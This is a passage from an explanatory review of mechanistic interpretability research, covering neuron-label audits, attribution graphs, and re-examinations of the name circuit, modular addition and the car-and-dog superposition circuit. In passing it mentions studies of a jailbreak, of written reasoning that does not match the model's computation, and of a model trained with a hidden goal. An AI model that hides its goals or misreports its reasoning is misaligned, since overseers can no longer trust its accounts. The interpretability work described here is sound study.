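The results depend most on how far the audit goes into weak activations. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people around him. Another responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Each of these neurons has one function under a strict threshold and several related functions under a loose one. The results also depend on whether the threshold is a percentile of all activations or a fraction of the strongest one. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, using strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

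The auditing tool also makes mistakes in the other direction. It listed "unrelated" jobs for the Titanic neuron because it used only the preceding text. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat".

Someone also has to decide what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", grew during training to detect "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A reader who saw only the finished neuron might count two jobs, but its history makes a single job more plausible. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the claim of a single job harder to refute, since a resourceful reader can connect almost any two things. Cammarata regards the percentages as a rough guide and added them because early reviewers wanted a number.

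#### Why 1.7% became 90%

The two figures do not show that neurons became fifty times easier to understand. The 2023 test measured how well a phrase predicted a neuron's activation token by token. The 2026 audit checked whether the text that activates a pole has one main subject, which is an easier test to pass. The explainers are also much better now, and the models differ.

The share of neurons that are interpretable can depend heavily on the model. Cammarata had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors. After some standard improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also reinterprets InceptionV1's car-and-dog circuit, once the standard example of unrelated concepts sharing neurons.

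Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested written descriptions more directly. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLP blocks into many "experts" and uses only a few for each token. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description, which another model then used in three ways:

- It judged whether the neuron would activate somewhere in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
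- It simulated the neuron's strong activations. Putting these in place of the real ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.
- It wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is the least impressive of these results, because a vague description such as "about ships" is enough to separate a passage about ships from a random one. The 73% is better evidence because the test requires predictions for individual tokens and measures their effect on the model, but it covers only strong activations.

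Tigges and colleagues defend focusing on strong activations with an ablation. For each token, they kept the 7.8% of expert neurons with the strongest activations and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. The result suggests that weak activations contribute little to the model's predictions, so a description that ignores them loses little.

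That result came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to stay within the same 2.9%. As models grew, the share of neurons they had to keep fell, but the number rose. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The original test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had left one always-active expert untouched, and counting that expert, the model had kept about 18% of its active neurons. These measurements concern how many neurons matter at once, so they don't contradict the estimate that 90% of poles have one job. inneratom-ai had planned a test of that estimate but had not published it by the end of November.

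#### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, came to a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining which words a neuron makes more likely, as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely, although the questions look unrelated.

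The standard automated description of this neuron doesn't mention John. Transluce, a research organisation, generated descriptions for all the neurons in the same model in 2024, based on the text that activates them. A survey of inputs alone would have classed this neuron as incoherent.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Because this is a share of cases, subtracting it from 100% doesn't give a figure comparable with the other audits. They also found that a neuron's output would keep roughly the same meaning in most other layers, which makes it easier to reuse one set of labels throughout a model.

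| Survey | What the researchers counted | Quick test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | Neurons | Does a phrase predict the activations? | About 1.7% pass |
| Kissane and colleagues | Attention heads | Do the head's main features seem related? | At least 90% have several roles |
| Cammarata | Poles of neurons | Does the pole have one main job? | Roughly 90% do |
| Shone and Dunlap | Occasions when a neuron contributes | Does it add two unrelated concepts at once? | About 1% or fewer |

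### From labels to behaviour

Even a perfect label for every neuron would leave most behaviour unexplained. If a model needs 286,000 neurons to predict one token, we can't tell from their labels which ones determined the answer or how they worked together. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2023 and said its eventual goal was to explain whole circuits.

Transluce made some progress on this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (November 2025), which traced circuits of individual neurons. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or a plural verb. This is compatible with the far larger counts from inneratom-ai, because keeping every prediction almost unchanged requires all the information the model has about the sentence. Switching between "is" and "are" requires only the information that differs between two similar sentences.

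testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objected that the Goodfire results depend on the documents and prompts used to produce them. Developers want interpretability partly to predict what a model will do in untested situations, so the post proposes testing the descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt. None of the audits described here reports that comparison.

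### A few hours per prompt

Anthropic's circuit tracing falls between these surveys and studies that take months. *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each case covers a single prompt, and Anthropic estimated that a person needs a few hours to understand the result, even when the prompt has only tens of words.

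The researchers first train a substitute for the model's MLP blocks. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that its features reproduce the MLP blocks' outputs in the same layer and later ones, rather than reconstructing activations at one point in the model. The substitute is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add its errors back as separate terms. They also freeze each head's attention at the values from the original run.

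Once these are fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the error terms. For any pair of features,

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × strength of its connection to the later one

If a feature for Dallas has an activation of 4 and its connection to a feature for Texas has a strength of 0.5, the Dallas feature contributes 2 to the Texas feature. An attribution graph is a map of these contributions from the prompt to the predicted token. An algorithm removes the minor contributions, and a researcher groups similar features and names the groups.

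In the graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", for example, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Because the graph describes the substitute model, it is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features in the real model, which then answered "Sacramento".

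The other case studies cover a wide range:

- **Rhyme.** Before starting the second line of a couplet, the model has already activated candidate rhymes such as "rabbit", and it builds the line towards one of them.
- **Addition.** For 36 + 59, one path estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out its last digit.
- **Languages.** Asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, the model uses many of the same features for the concept and different ones for the language.
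- **Diagnosis.** A list of symptoms activates features for a likely illness, which lead the model to ask about another symptom of that illness.
- **Unknown names.** Features for declining to answer are active by default, and features for familiar people suppress them.
- **Safety.** Several studies examine refusals, a jailbreak, written reasoning that doesn't match the computation, and a model trained to have a hidden goal.

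Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs captured only part of the mechanism. At a few hours per prompt and one success in four, each satisfying account takes a day or two of work, which is still far less than the curve detectors took.

The estimate is informal, but few papers on circuits report one at all. The published cases come from the successful quarter of prompts. They show that one method can produce insight into how the model handles poetry, arithmetic and medicine, but they provide little evidence about how it handles the other three quarters.

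Some of the failures are predictable. Because the researchers freeze attention, an attribution graph can't show why a head attended to one word rather than another. In the name task from GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads work mainly by redirecting other heads' attention, so a graph would miss the central step. Each graph also covers only one prompt, and the model may compute the answer differently when the question is reworded.

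### Errors that a larger sample won't fix

Plausible neuron labels are often too broad, which *NeuronScope* (2026) attributes to the practice of requiring one description per neuron. If a neuron responds to two unrelated patterns, only a vague phrase covers both, and a vague phrase is hard to prove wrong. The system instead revises its explanations repeatedly, using the neuron's activations as feedback.

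*Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even neurons highly salient for one concept respond to others, and that the different concepts tend to occupy separate ranges of activation with little overlap. Reading only the strongest activations would therefore reveal one concept and make the neuron seem to respond to nothing else. The ablation by Tigges and colleagues suggests that the lower ranges matter little on average, but an average over ordinary text can hide a large effect in a few rare cases.

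Weak tests do the most harm when researchers are looking for something rare. Suppose 300 of a model's 300,000 neurons respond to deception, and a quick test detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 270 neurons that respond to deception and 2,997 that don't, so only about 8% of its detections are correct. Testing ten times as many neurons would multiply both counts by ten and leave that percentage unchanged.

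This is tolerable if the team only wants candidates, because closer study will eliminate the wrong ones. It is much worse if the team wants to know how common such neurons are. The test flagged 1.09% of neurons, about eleven times the true share. A team that has measured the test's error rates on a hand-checked sample can correct for this:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

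Here the result is (1.09% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or about 0.1%, which is correct. But if the hand-checked sample had put the false alarm rate at 1.05% instead of 1%, the estimate would have fallen by more than half. Estimates for common properties are less sensitive to such errors. If the Qwen3-32B audit was wrong about two poles in every hundred, the true share with one main job might be 88% or 92% instead of 90%, but the 2–4% that nobody yet understands could be twice as large or close to zero.

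## Published explanations examined a second time

A hand-checked sample gives a reliable error rate for a survey only if the close studies behind the sample are right. Researchers have re-examined several of the best-known close studies. This section covers three: the name circuit in GPT-2 small, the method small networks use to add numbers, and a circuit in InceptionV1 that seemed to store information about cars in dog neurons.

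All three explanations turned out to have faults, of different kinds. An explanation is wrong if the model does something else. It is incomplete if the parts it describes are real but other parts also matter. It is too general if it holds for the case studied but not for every case people applied it to.

### The name circuit's worst prompts

Wang and colleagues judged their 26-head circuit mainly by averages over many prompts, which can hide prompts where the circuit fails badly. To find the worst failures, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, paired each of 1,000 ordinary prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and ran the circuit on all million pairs. For each pair, they measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's, which is 0 when the two are identical.

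They did the same for two other published circuits. The greater-than circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. The docstring circuit predicts the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function.

| Circuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
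| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Many of the name prompts on which the circuit did worst had someone giving a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. Their data contained only eight objects, so the circuit may do as badly on others. The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's.

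If measured in natural logarithms, the usual unit, an average divergence of 5.15 means that the words the model favours are typically about 170 times less probable when the circuit runs alone. This does not contradict the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported, because the newer test is harsher in two ways. It compares predictions for the whole vocabulary, while the original score compared only two names, so a circuit could still assign a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John" and do badly on the newer test. It also lets the corrupted prompt have a different object and place, so the parts of the model outside the circuit supply the wrong object and place.

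Looking for bad cases doesn't require a huge sample. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 random prompts are enough to set an upper bound, with 95% confidence, on the divergence for all but the worst 1% of prompts.

### When both names appear twice

Wang and colleagues' three-step procedure depends on crossing out the one name that appears twice. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts on which this procedure should fail. They inserted "Mary was happy" into the usual sentence about John, Mary and the drink. Both names then appear twice, so crossing out the repeated names leaves no name to predict. GPT-2 small still assigns "Mary" about eight times the probability of "John".

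They ran the model and the original circuit on 200 prompts of each kind. For this test, they measured faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

On the altered prompts, the circuit does the task better than the model it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation, which isolates the circuit by replacing every path outside it with an average. The heads that detect repetition keep their input only from the second "John", because no other name was repeated in the original sentences. The paths that could carry information from the second "Mary" to these heads have been replaced, so the circuit suppresses "John" every time and gives the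 right answer. In the full model, one S-inhibition head divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", which makes the model less confident.

Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. The new circuits contained every head of the original, and the edges overlapped by 92% with "Mary" twice and 85% with "Mary" three times. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. The overlap shows that the same heads take part, but the three-step procedure is still too general. It was always a simplification, and Wang and colleagues had themselves found that the position of the repeated name affects the model more than the name itself.

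### How an average hid the model's errors

Both of those studies changed the test or the prompts. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found a gap using only the original 15 templates. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. An explanation of how the model chooses a name should also account for these errors, so the researchers measured the circuit's agreement with the model separately for right and wrong answers.

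The hand-built circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956. It agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but it reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors and gave the correct name on the rest. Guessing at random between the two names would have reproduced about half of the errors.

Faithfulness could not reveal this because errors make up less than 1% of the prompts. Suppose that on every error the model's logit difference is −0.5 and the circuit's is +0.5. The difference of 1 on each of those 884 prompts would raise the average over 100,000 prompts by less than 0.01, which is too small to notice when the model's average is about 3.5. Counting matching answers over all the prompts doesn't reveal the problem either. The circuit matches the model about 98.8% of the time, and a circuit that reproduced none of the errors would match it 98.6% of the time.

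The circuit fails to reproduce most of the model's errors, and little of this is because errors are close calls that any small disturbance would reverse. Zhang and colleagues paired errors with correct answers that the model had chosen by equally narrow margins. The circuit matched the model on 94.9% of these correct answers and 14.8% of the errors.

Circuits selected by algorithms did not do much better. ACDC's reproduced 11.8% of the model's errors, and EAP-IG's reproduced 41.7% while keeping a fifth of the model's edges. Both algorithms were designed to match the model's whole output, including wrong answers, but the model had answered only 135 of the 13,000 search prompts incorrectly. When the researchers gave errors half of the total weight in the search, the share of errors ACDC's circuit reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, and its agreement with the model on correct answers fell from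 98.7% to 91.0%.

Circuits often reproduce a model's errors less well than its correct answers, and the name circuit is an extreme case. The rarity of errors in the examples used to find a circuit doesn't fully explain this. Zhang and colleagues also tested circuits for multiple-choice science questions in Gemma-2, where 38% of the search examples were errors. A circuit with 1% of the edges preserved 80.3% of the right answers and 54.4% of the wrong ones. Some gaps of this kind shrank once the researchers allowed for close calls, and one docstring circuit reproduced errors slightly better than correct answers.

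#### What the circuit had left out

Zhang and colleagues next looked for the missing parts. They used an automated search to select 63 of 3,574 possible additions, each consisting of one head at one position in the sentence. They then tested the enlarged circuit on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors.

| Circuit | Errors reproduced | Agreement on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.2% | 99.3% |
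| With 63 additions | 75.1% | 98.9% |

The 63 additions contribute something specific that neither the circuit's larger size nor a bias towards the repeated name explains. A larger circuit tends to resemble the model more closely whatever it contains, but random additions with the same structure reproduced a median of 29.3% of the errors and never more than 41.3%. Biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name reproduced 20.4%.

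In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model wrongly answers "Courtney". Among other things, the added heads carry information about the object, here the bone, to the S-inhibition heads, which then do less to turn the name movers away from "Courtney". Replacing that information with its counterpart from a prompt about a snack corrected 107 of the 137 errors that the added heads had reproduced. When the researchers repeated the swap with the S-inhibition heads' output held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so much of the effect passes through these heads. A second route, in which first-layer heads alter how the model represents the correct name, was enough to reproduce 35 of the errors.

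Zhang and colleagues don't know which property of a bone matters. But their result is consistent with the results for kisses and necklaces two years earlier, and it suggests a possible path by which an object affects the choice of name.

The original account of this circuit is incomplete rather than wrong. The S-inhibition heads and name movers do what Wang and colleagues described, and they produce errors when they receive input that the original circuit left out. Completing the account enlarges the circuit from 26 heads-at-positions to 89, and the larger circuit still misses a quarter of the errors.

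### Adding on a circle

However many kinds of prompt researchers try on a language model, there may always be another. Modular addition avoids this problem. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. There are only 12,769 possible inputs, so a researcher can run them all.

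They found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation. The method is easier to follow with 7 in place of 113. For example, 5 + 4 is 9, which becomes 2 after subtracting 7.

1. **Placing the numbers.** Seven numbers share a circle of 360°, so each step is 51.4°. That puts 5 at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are −0.223 and −0.975 for 5, and −0.901 and −0.434 for 4.
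2. **Rotating.** If A and B are the two angles, the standard identities give the cosine and sine of their sum:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

3. **Reading the answer.** These values belong to 102.9°, which is the position of 2. The network scores every candidate answer, at angle C, by cos(A + B − C). The score is 1 when C matches the sum and lower everywhere else.

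With only one circle, the answers next to the correct one score almost as high as it does. The network therefore uses several circles, each with a different spacing between consecutive numbers, and adds up the scores. On the second circle below, each number is twice as far around as on the first.

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First circle | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
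| Second circle | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The correct answer's lead over the nearest wrong answer grows from 0.38 to 1.60. The larger lead matters much more with 113 numbers, because the correct answer's neighbours on the slowest circle would score 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. The network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied used five circles, and a sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in its logits, a share that few explanations of any network have matched.

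#### A second way to add

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks with small changes to their design and starting weights. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, they report that some networks used the same rotation method as before, which they call the Clock, while others used a method no one had described.

In this second method, the Pizza, the network averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint between 5 and 4 lies at an angle of 231.4°, halfway between their angles. Doubling that angle and subtracting a full turn gives 102.9°, which is again the angle of 2.

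Averaging gives a weak signal when two numbers lie almost opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre. The midpoint of 5 and 4 is 0.90 from the centre, but the midpoint of 5 and 2 is only 0.22 from it. A Pizza network's scores therefore depend on how far apart the two numbers are, while a Clock network's do not, which helps researchers tell the two apart. Networks with attention fixed equally on both numbers learned the Pizza. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, and some networks ran several methods side by side.

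This evidence refutes the broader idea that networks trained on modular addition learn the Clock, but not what Nanda, Chan and colleagues found in their own network.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of doing the same thing, and that this account also covers networks with several layers. It compares what the networks do to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets several remainders together identify a number. For example, if a number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and 4 when divided by 5, it must be 14. Since 113 is prime, it has no such divisors. But a neuron tuned to one circle responds to a set of numbers spaced roughly evenly apart, which works as an approximate remainder, and several circles together leave only one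 possible answer.

Whether there is one algorithm or two then depends on how much detail the description keeps. The shared description is enough to explain why a network needs several circles, but predicting which pairs of numbers give the network the weakest signal still requires knowing whether it averages or multiplies.

### Two explanations of the same task

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third, in which every step can be undone. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the rotation method to groups like this one.

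They proposed that the network represents each member as a matrix, a grid of numbers, so that multiplying matrices imitates combining members. For inputs a and b, it scores a candidate answer c by

score = trace of (matrix for a × matrix for b × inverse of the matrix for c)

The trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. When c is correct, the inverse cancels the other two matrices, leaving the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For rotations of a circle, the trace is 2 cos(A + B − C), so the Clock is a special case.

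In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues trained networks on rearrangements of five and six objects and came to a different conclusion. Sorting the 120 rearrangements of five objects by where the first object ends up gives five blocks of 24, called cosets. They found neurons that respond to the block and ignore differences within it. Each neuron narrows down the answer, and neurons using many different sortings together identify it.

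Both explanations could look right because some evidence fits both. A neuron that responds to such blocks can also be written as a combination of just a few matrix representations. Finding a few representations in a network's weights therefore doesn't show which explanation is correct, and more evidence of the same kind would not have helped.

In 2024, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues set a stricter test in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it is accurate with less effort than running every possible input. A network that combines two of 120 rearrangements has 14,400 possible inputs. They identified structure that both earlier accounts had missed and used their own account to construct such a proof. The proof ran three times faster than checking every input, and it guaranteed at least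 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained.

Both earlier explanations were incomplete, since neither gave a useful guarantee when used alone. The newer explanation remains unverified for the other 55% of networks, where high accuracy was not proved, though it may still be true of them. Researchers can test these tiny networks on every possible input, but even complete results were not enough to determine how the networks compute their answers.

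### The car-and-dog circuit

The third explanation influenced how researchers study neural networks in general. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Sharing neurons does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together.

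The standard example of superposition came from *Zoom In*, published in 2020 by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues. In one layer of InceptionV1, they found a neuron that detected cars. In the next layer, its signal seemed to spread across a set of neurons that mainly detected dogs. They interpreted this as a way of storing "car" so that later neurons could recover it from the right combination of dog neurons. If networks store concepts this way, researchers have to untangle them before studying them, and sparse autoencoders are a tool for doing that.

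Cammarata now says this was a mistake. No later neuron uses the supposed combination. It was the only such circuit in *Zoom In*. Cammarata calls it "the only one I ever saw" and knows of no other published example.

An article by 高 (2026) on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes the new interpretation. The "dog" neurons detect objects that face the camera and look symmetrical, including both dogs and cars. The signal for a car gains the information that the car faces forwards, then continues to later circuits that classify cars and dogs. The original researchers had judged the neurons partly from artificial images, which an algorithm adjusts to excite a neuron as much as possible. The training data contained far more dogs than cars, so those images tended to turn into dogs.

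A second look at a famous neuron that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars found that it detects V shapes, and that round shapes reduce its activation. This explanation is more persuasive than a new label alone would be, because the neuron also responds to flames and V-shaped jets of water, which neither "cat" nor "car" would predict.

Cammarata proposes recursive generalization instead of superposition. In this account, a neuron starts with one concept and extends to related ones. If a network has too little room, its neurons should then cover broader but still coherent categories, rather than become arbitrary mixtures as superposition predicts.

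Cammarata tested this by cutting one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining. All ten remained understandable, and one of them covered the curves and rings that ten separate detectors had handled. This layer is an easier test than some, because superposition works best for concepts that rarely occur, and curves occur in almost every photograph. A better test compares improved versions of the whole network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller versions, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while the larger ones had neurons for specific cars.

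### The case that remains for superposition

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts much of this for neurons but still expects superposition in the residual stream, the model's running sum. This is plausible because GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, which all write to a vector of 768 numbers. At most 768 directions can be perpendicular to one another, so the neurons' outputs have to overlap.

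Some overlap is tolerable. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√768, or 0.036, so a component that reads one concept picks up about 3.6% of any other active concept. With 100 others active at equal strength, the errors partly cancel but still total roughly √100 × 0.036 = 0.36 of the signal, which is already large. Linsefors argues that adding superposition in the neurons would create too much interference, and that correcting for it would probably take more resources than the superposition saved.

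Evidence about neurons can't settle what happens in the residual stream. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, a model might represent no more concepts than it has neurons, and give them perpendicular directions that don't line up with single neurons. Every neuron would then respond to a mixture of concepts. The car-and-dog circuit seemed important because it appeared to show superposition itself, not just neurons with mixed responses.

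InceptionV1 also provides contrary evidence. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), Gorton used sparse autoencoders to split up some polysemantic neurons and to find curve detectors that fill gaps in the known set and are not apparent in any single neuron. According to 高, Cammarata replied that features from sparse autoencoders respond several times more broadly than the original neurons, so the tool may have created some of the apparent structure. That is a reason to check the additional detectors, but it doesn't show that they are artifacts.

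Facts raise a similar question, because a model seems to spread each one over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually still gets a fact right unless researchers alter many neurons at once. But these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, which arbitrary packing would not produce.

Some of the apparent order could come from the way researchers measure it. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses which tokens each expert receives, so an expert's neurons can look selective when measured only on those tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm and found the neurons almost as selective, which means much of the order there came from the sorting. The check has not yet been run on the model in Goodfire's main tests, where routing depends less on the token.

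Other critics object to the scale of the claim. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center's estimate that less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings are understood. His objection would stand even if every neuron had a clear label. In the same account, Chris Potts of Stanford calls the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda doesn't consider it a significant update to the big picture.

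The car-and-dog circuit therefore no longer supports superposition. The case that neurons pack features arbitrarily is now weaker, but the case for superposition in the residual stream never depended on that circuit.

### Too little depth or too few cases

An explanation can fail because the first researchers stopped too early. It can also fail because they explained their case well and readers assumed the explanation also applied to other cases. Further work on the same case would fix the first problem but not the second.

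The name circuit mainly lacked depth. The errors it failed to account for occurred in the original model on the original templates, but testing on 100,000 prompts did not reveal them until Zhang and colleagues separated wrong answers from right ones. Only the three-step procedure lacked breadth, since it failed on a kind of sentence that the templates did not include.

Modular addition, by contrast, required breadth. Nanda, Chan and colleagues had explained nearly all of what their network did, and studying it for another year would not have revealed the Pizza algorithm, because that network did not use it. Finding the algorithm required training other networks. The dispute over rearrangements was again about depth. Each side had looked at enough networks to notice a pattern, but neither had run a test that its own explanation would pass and the other side's would fail.

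The work on the car-and-dog circuit lacked both depth and breadth, and the lack of breadth did more damage. Closer study might have shown that no later neurons read the combination. But even a correct reading of one circuit in one image classifier could not have shown that networks in general pack concepts together. Likewise, one misread circuit doesn't show that superposition is rare, and neither do six years without a second published example, unless people were looking for one. A search with a reported count of the circuits examined, and of those with the right structure, would be much better evidence for either side.

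## The same mechanism in other models and training runs

A team that spends six months explaining a circuit in one model has also explained part of every other model that contains it. But if every model does the task in its own way, the explanation covers only one model, which its developer may soon replace. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) argue in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that if mechanisms recur, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of circuits and look up each new model in it. Otherwise, months of manual work on low-level details make less sense, and the effort should go to automated methods instead.

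Much of the evidence dates from 2023 and 2024 and concerns GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of small open models. Pythia is popular for such comparisons because its developers released 154 checkpoints from each model's training, as well as extra training runs with different seeds. The comparisons from 2025 and 2026 include newer model families, but these models are also small.

### Five ways in which circuits can match

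Two models can have the same circuit in some respects but not others. For example, heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job in two training runs. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five respects in which a claim about one model might carry over to another.

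| Respect | What the models share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Parts that do the same job | Both have heads that attend to the previous token |
| Position | The depth at which those parts lie | Both have them in the middle layers |
| Development | The point in training when they appear | Both acquire them after about 2 billion tokens |
| Relation | How the parts connect to others | In both, induction heads read what these heads write |
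| Configuration | Their geometry | In both, their weights lie in a similar region |

Trott treats a match in function as the minimum for saying that two models have the same circuit. The other four kinds of match can make the claim more convincing and precise. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that process computer code, similarly separates the concepts that two models share from the layers where they appear.

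Trott tested development and position on heads that attend to the previous token. The test covered nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. Every model read ten English stories of about a thousand words each, and each head received a score:

previous-token score = average share of attention that a token gives to the token just before it

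A head that always attends to the previous token scores 1. In each model, the highest-scoring head's score began to rise after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation across all 36 models. Larger models started slightly earlier and reached higher scores.

The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, the positions had little in common beyond some tendency towards the middle layers.

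Trott deliberately chose an easy case, since looking one token back is simple and useful to any language model. The score measures only where a head attends, not whether the model uses the result. Because Trott followed the highest score at each checkpoint, one head could have replaced another without changing the curve.

### Heads that change jobs during training

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that heads do replace one another. They followed four tasks, including the name task and the greater-than task, through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

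In the 160-million-parameter model, a head in layer 4 began copying names after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday" lost that role to a head six layers later. The model's performance on the tasks stayed stable.

To learn whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, the researchers worked out the name circuit at the end of training and divided it into three steps: detecting repetition, S-inhibition, and raising or lowering the names. They then measured each step at earlier checkpoints:

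share of a step = effect of ablating the named heads ÷ effect of ablating everything that could affect that step

If ablating the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers lowers the logit difference by 1.5, and ablating all earlier input to the name movers lowers it by 2, the S-inhibition heads' share is 75%. The measured shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. They did not change dramatically when individual heads changed function, and they were also high in the larger models.

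Some details differed between models. The 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate token heads in its circuit, while the larger ones did. Copy suppression heads, which work against the right answer in GPT-2 small, help in Pythia by making the wrong name less likely. Circuits also tended to have more parts in larger models (correlations of 0.6 to 0.9).

This is good evidence that the main steps persist, but with a share of 50%, a second method could develop alongside the first. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions, and that all their models belong to one family trained on the same data.

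#### Ten runs of one model

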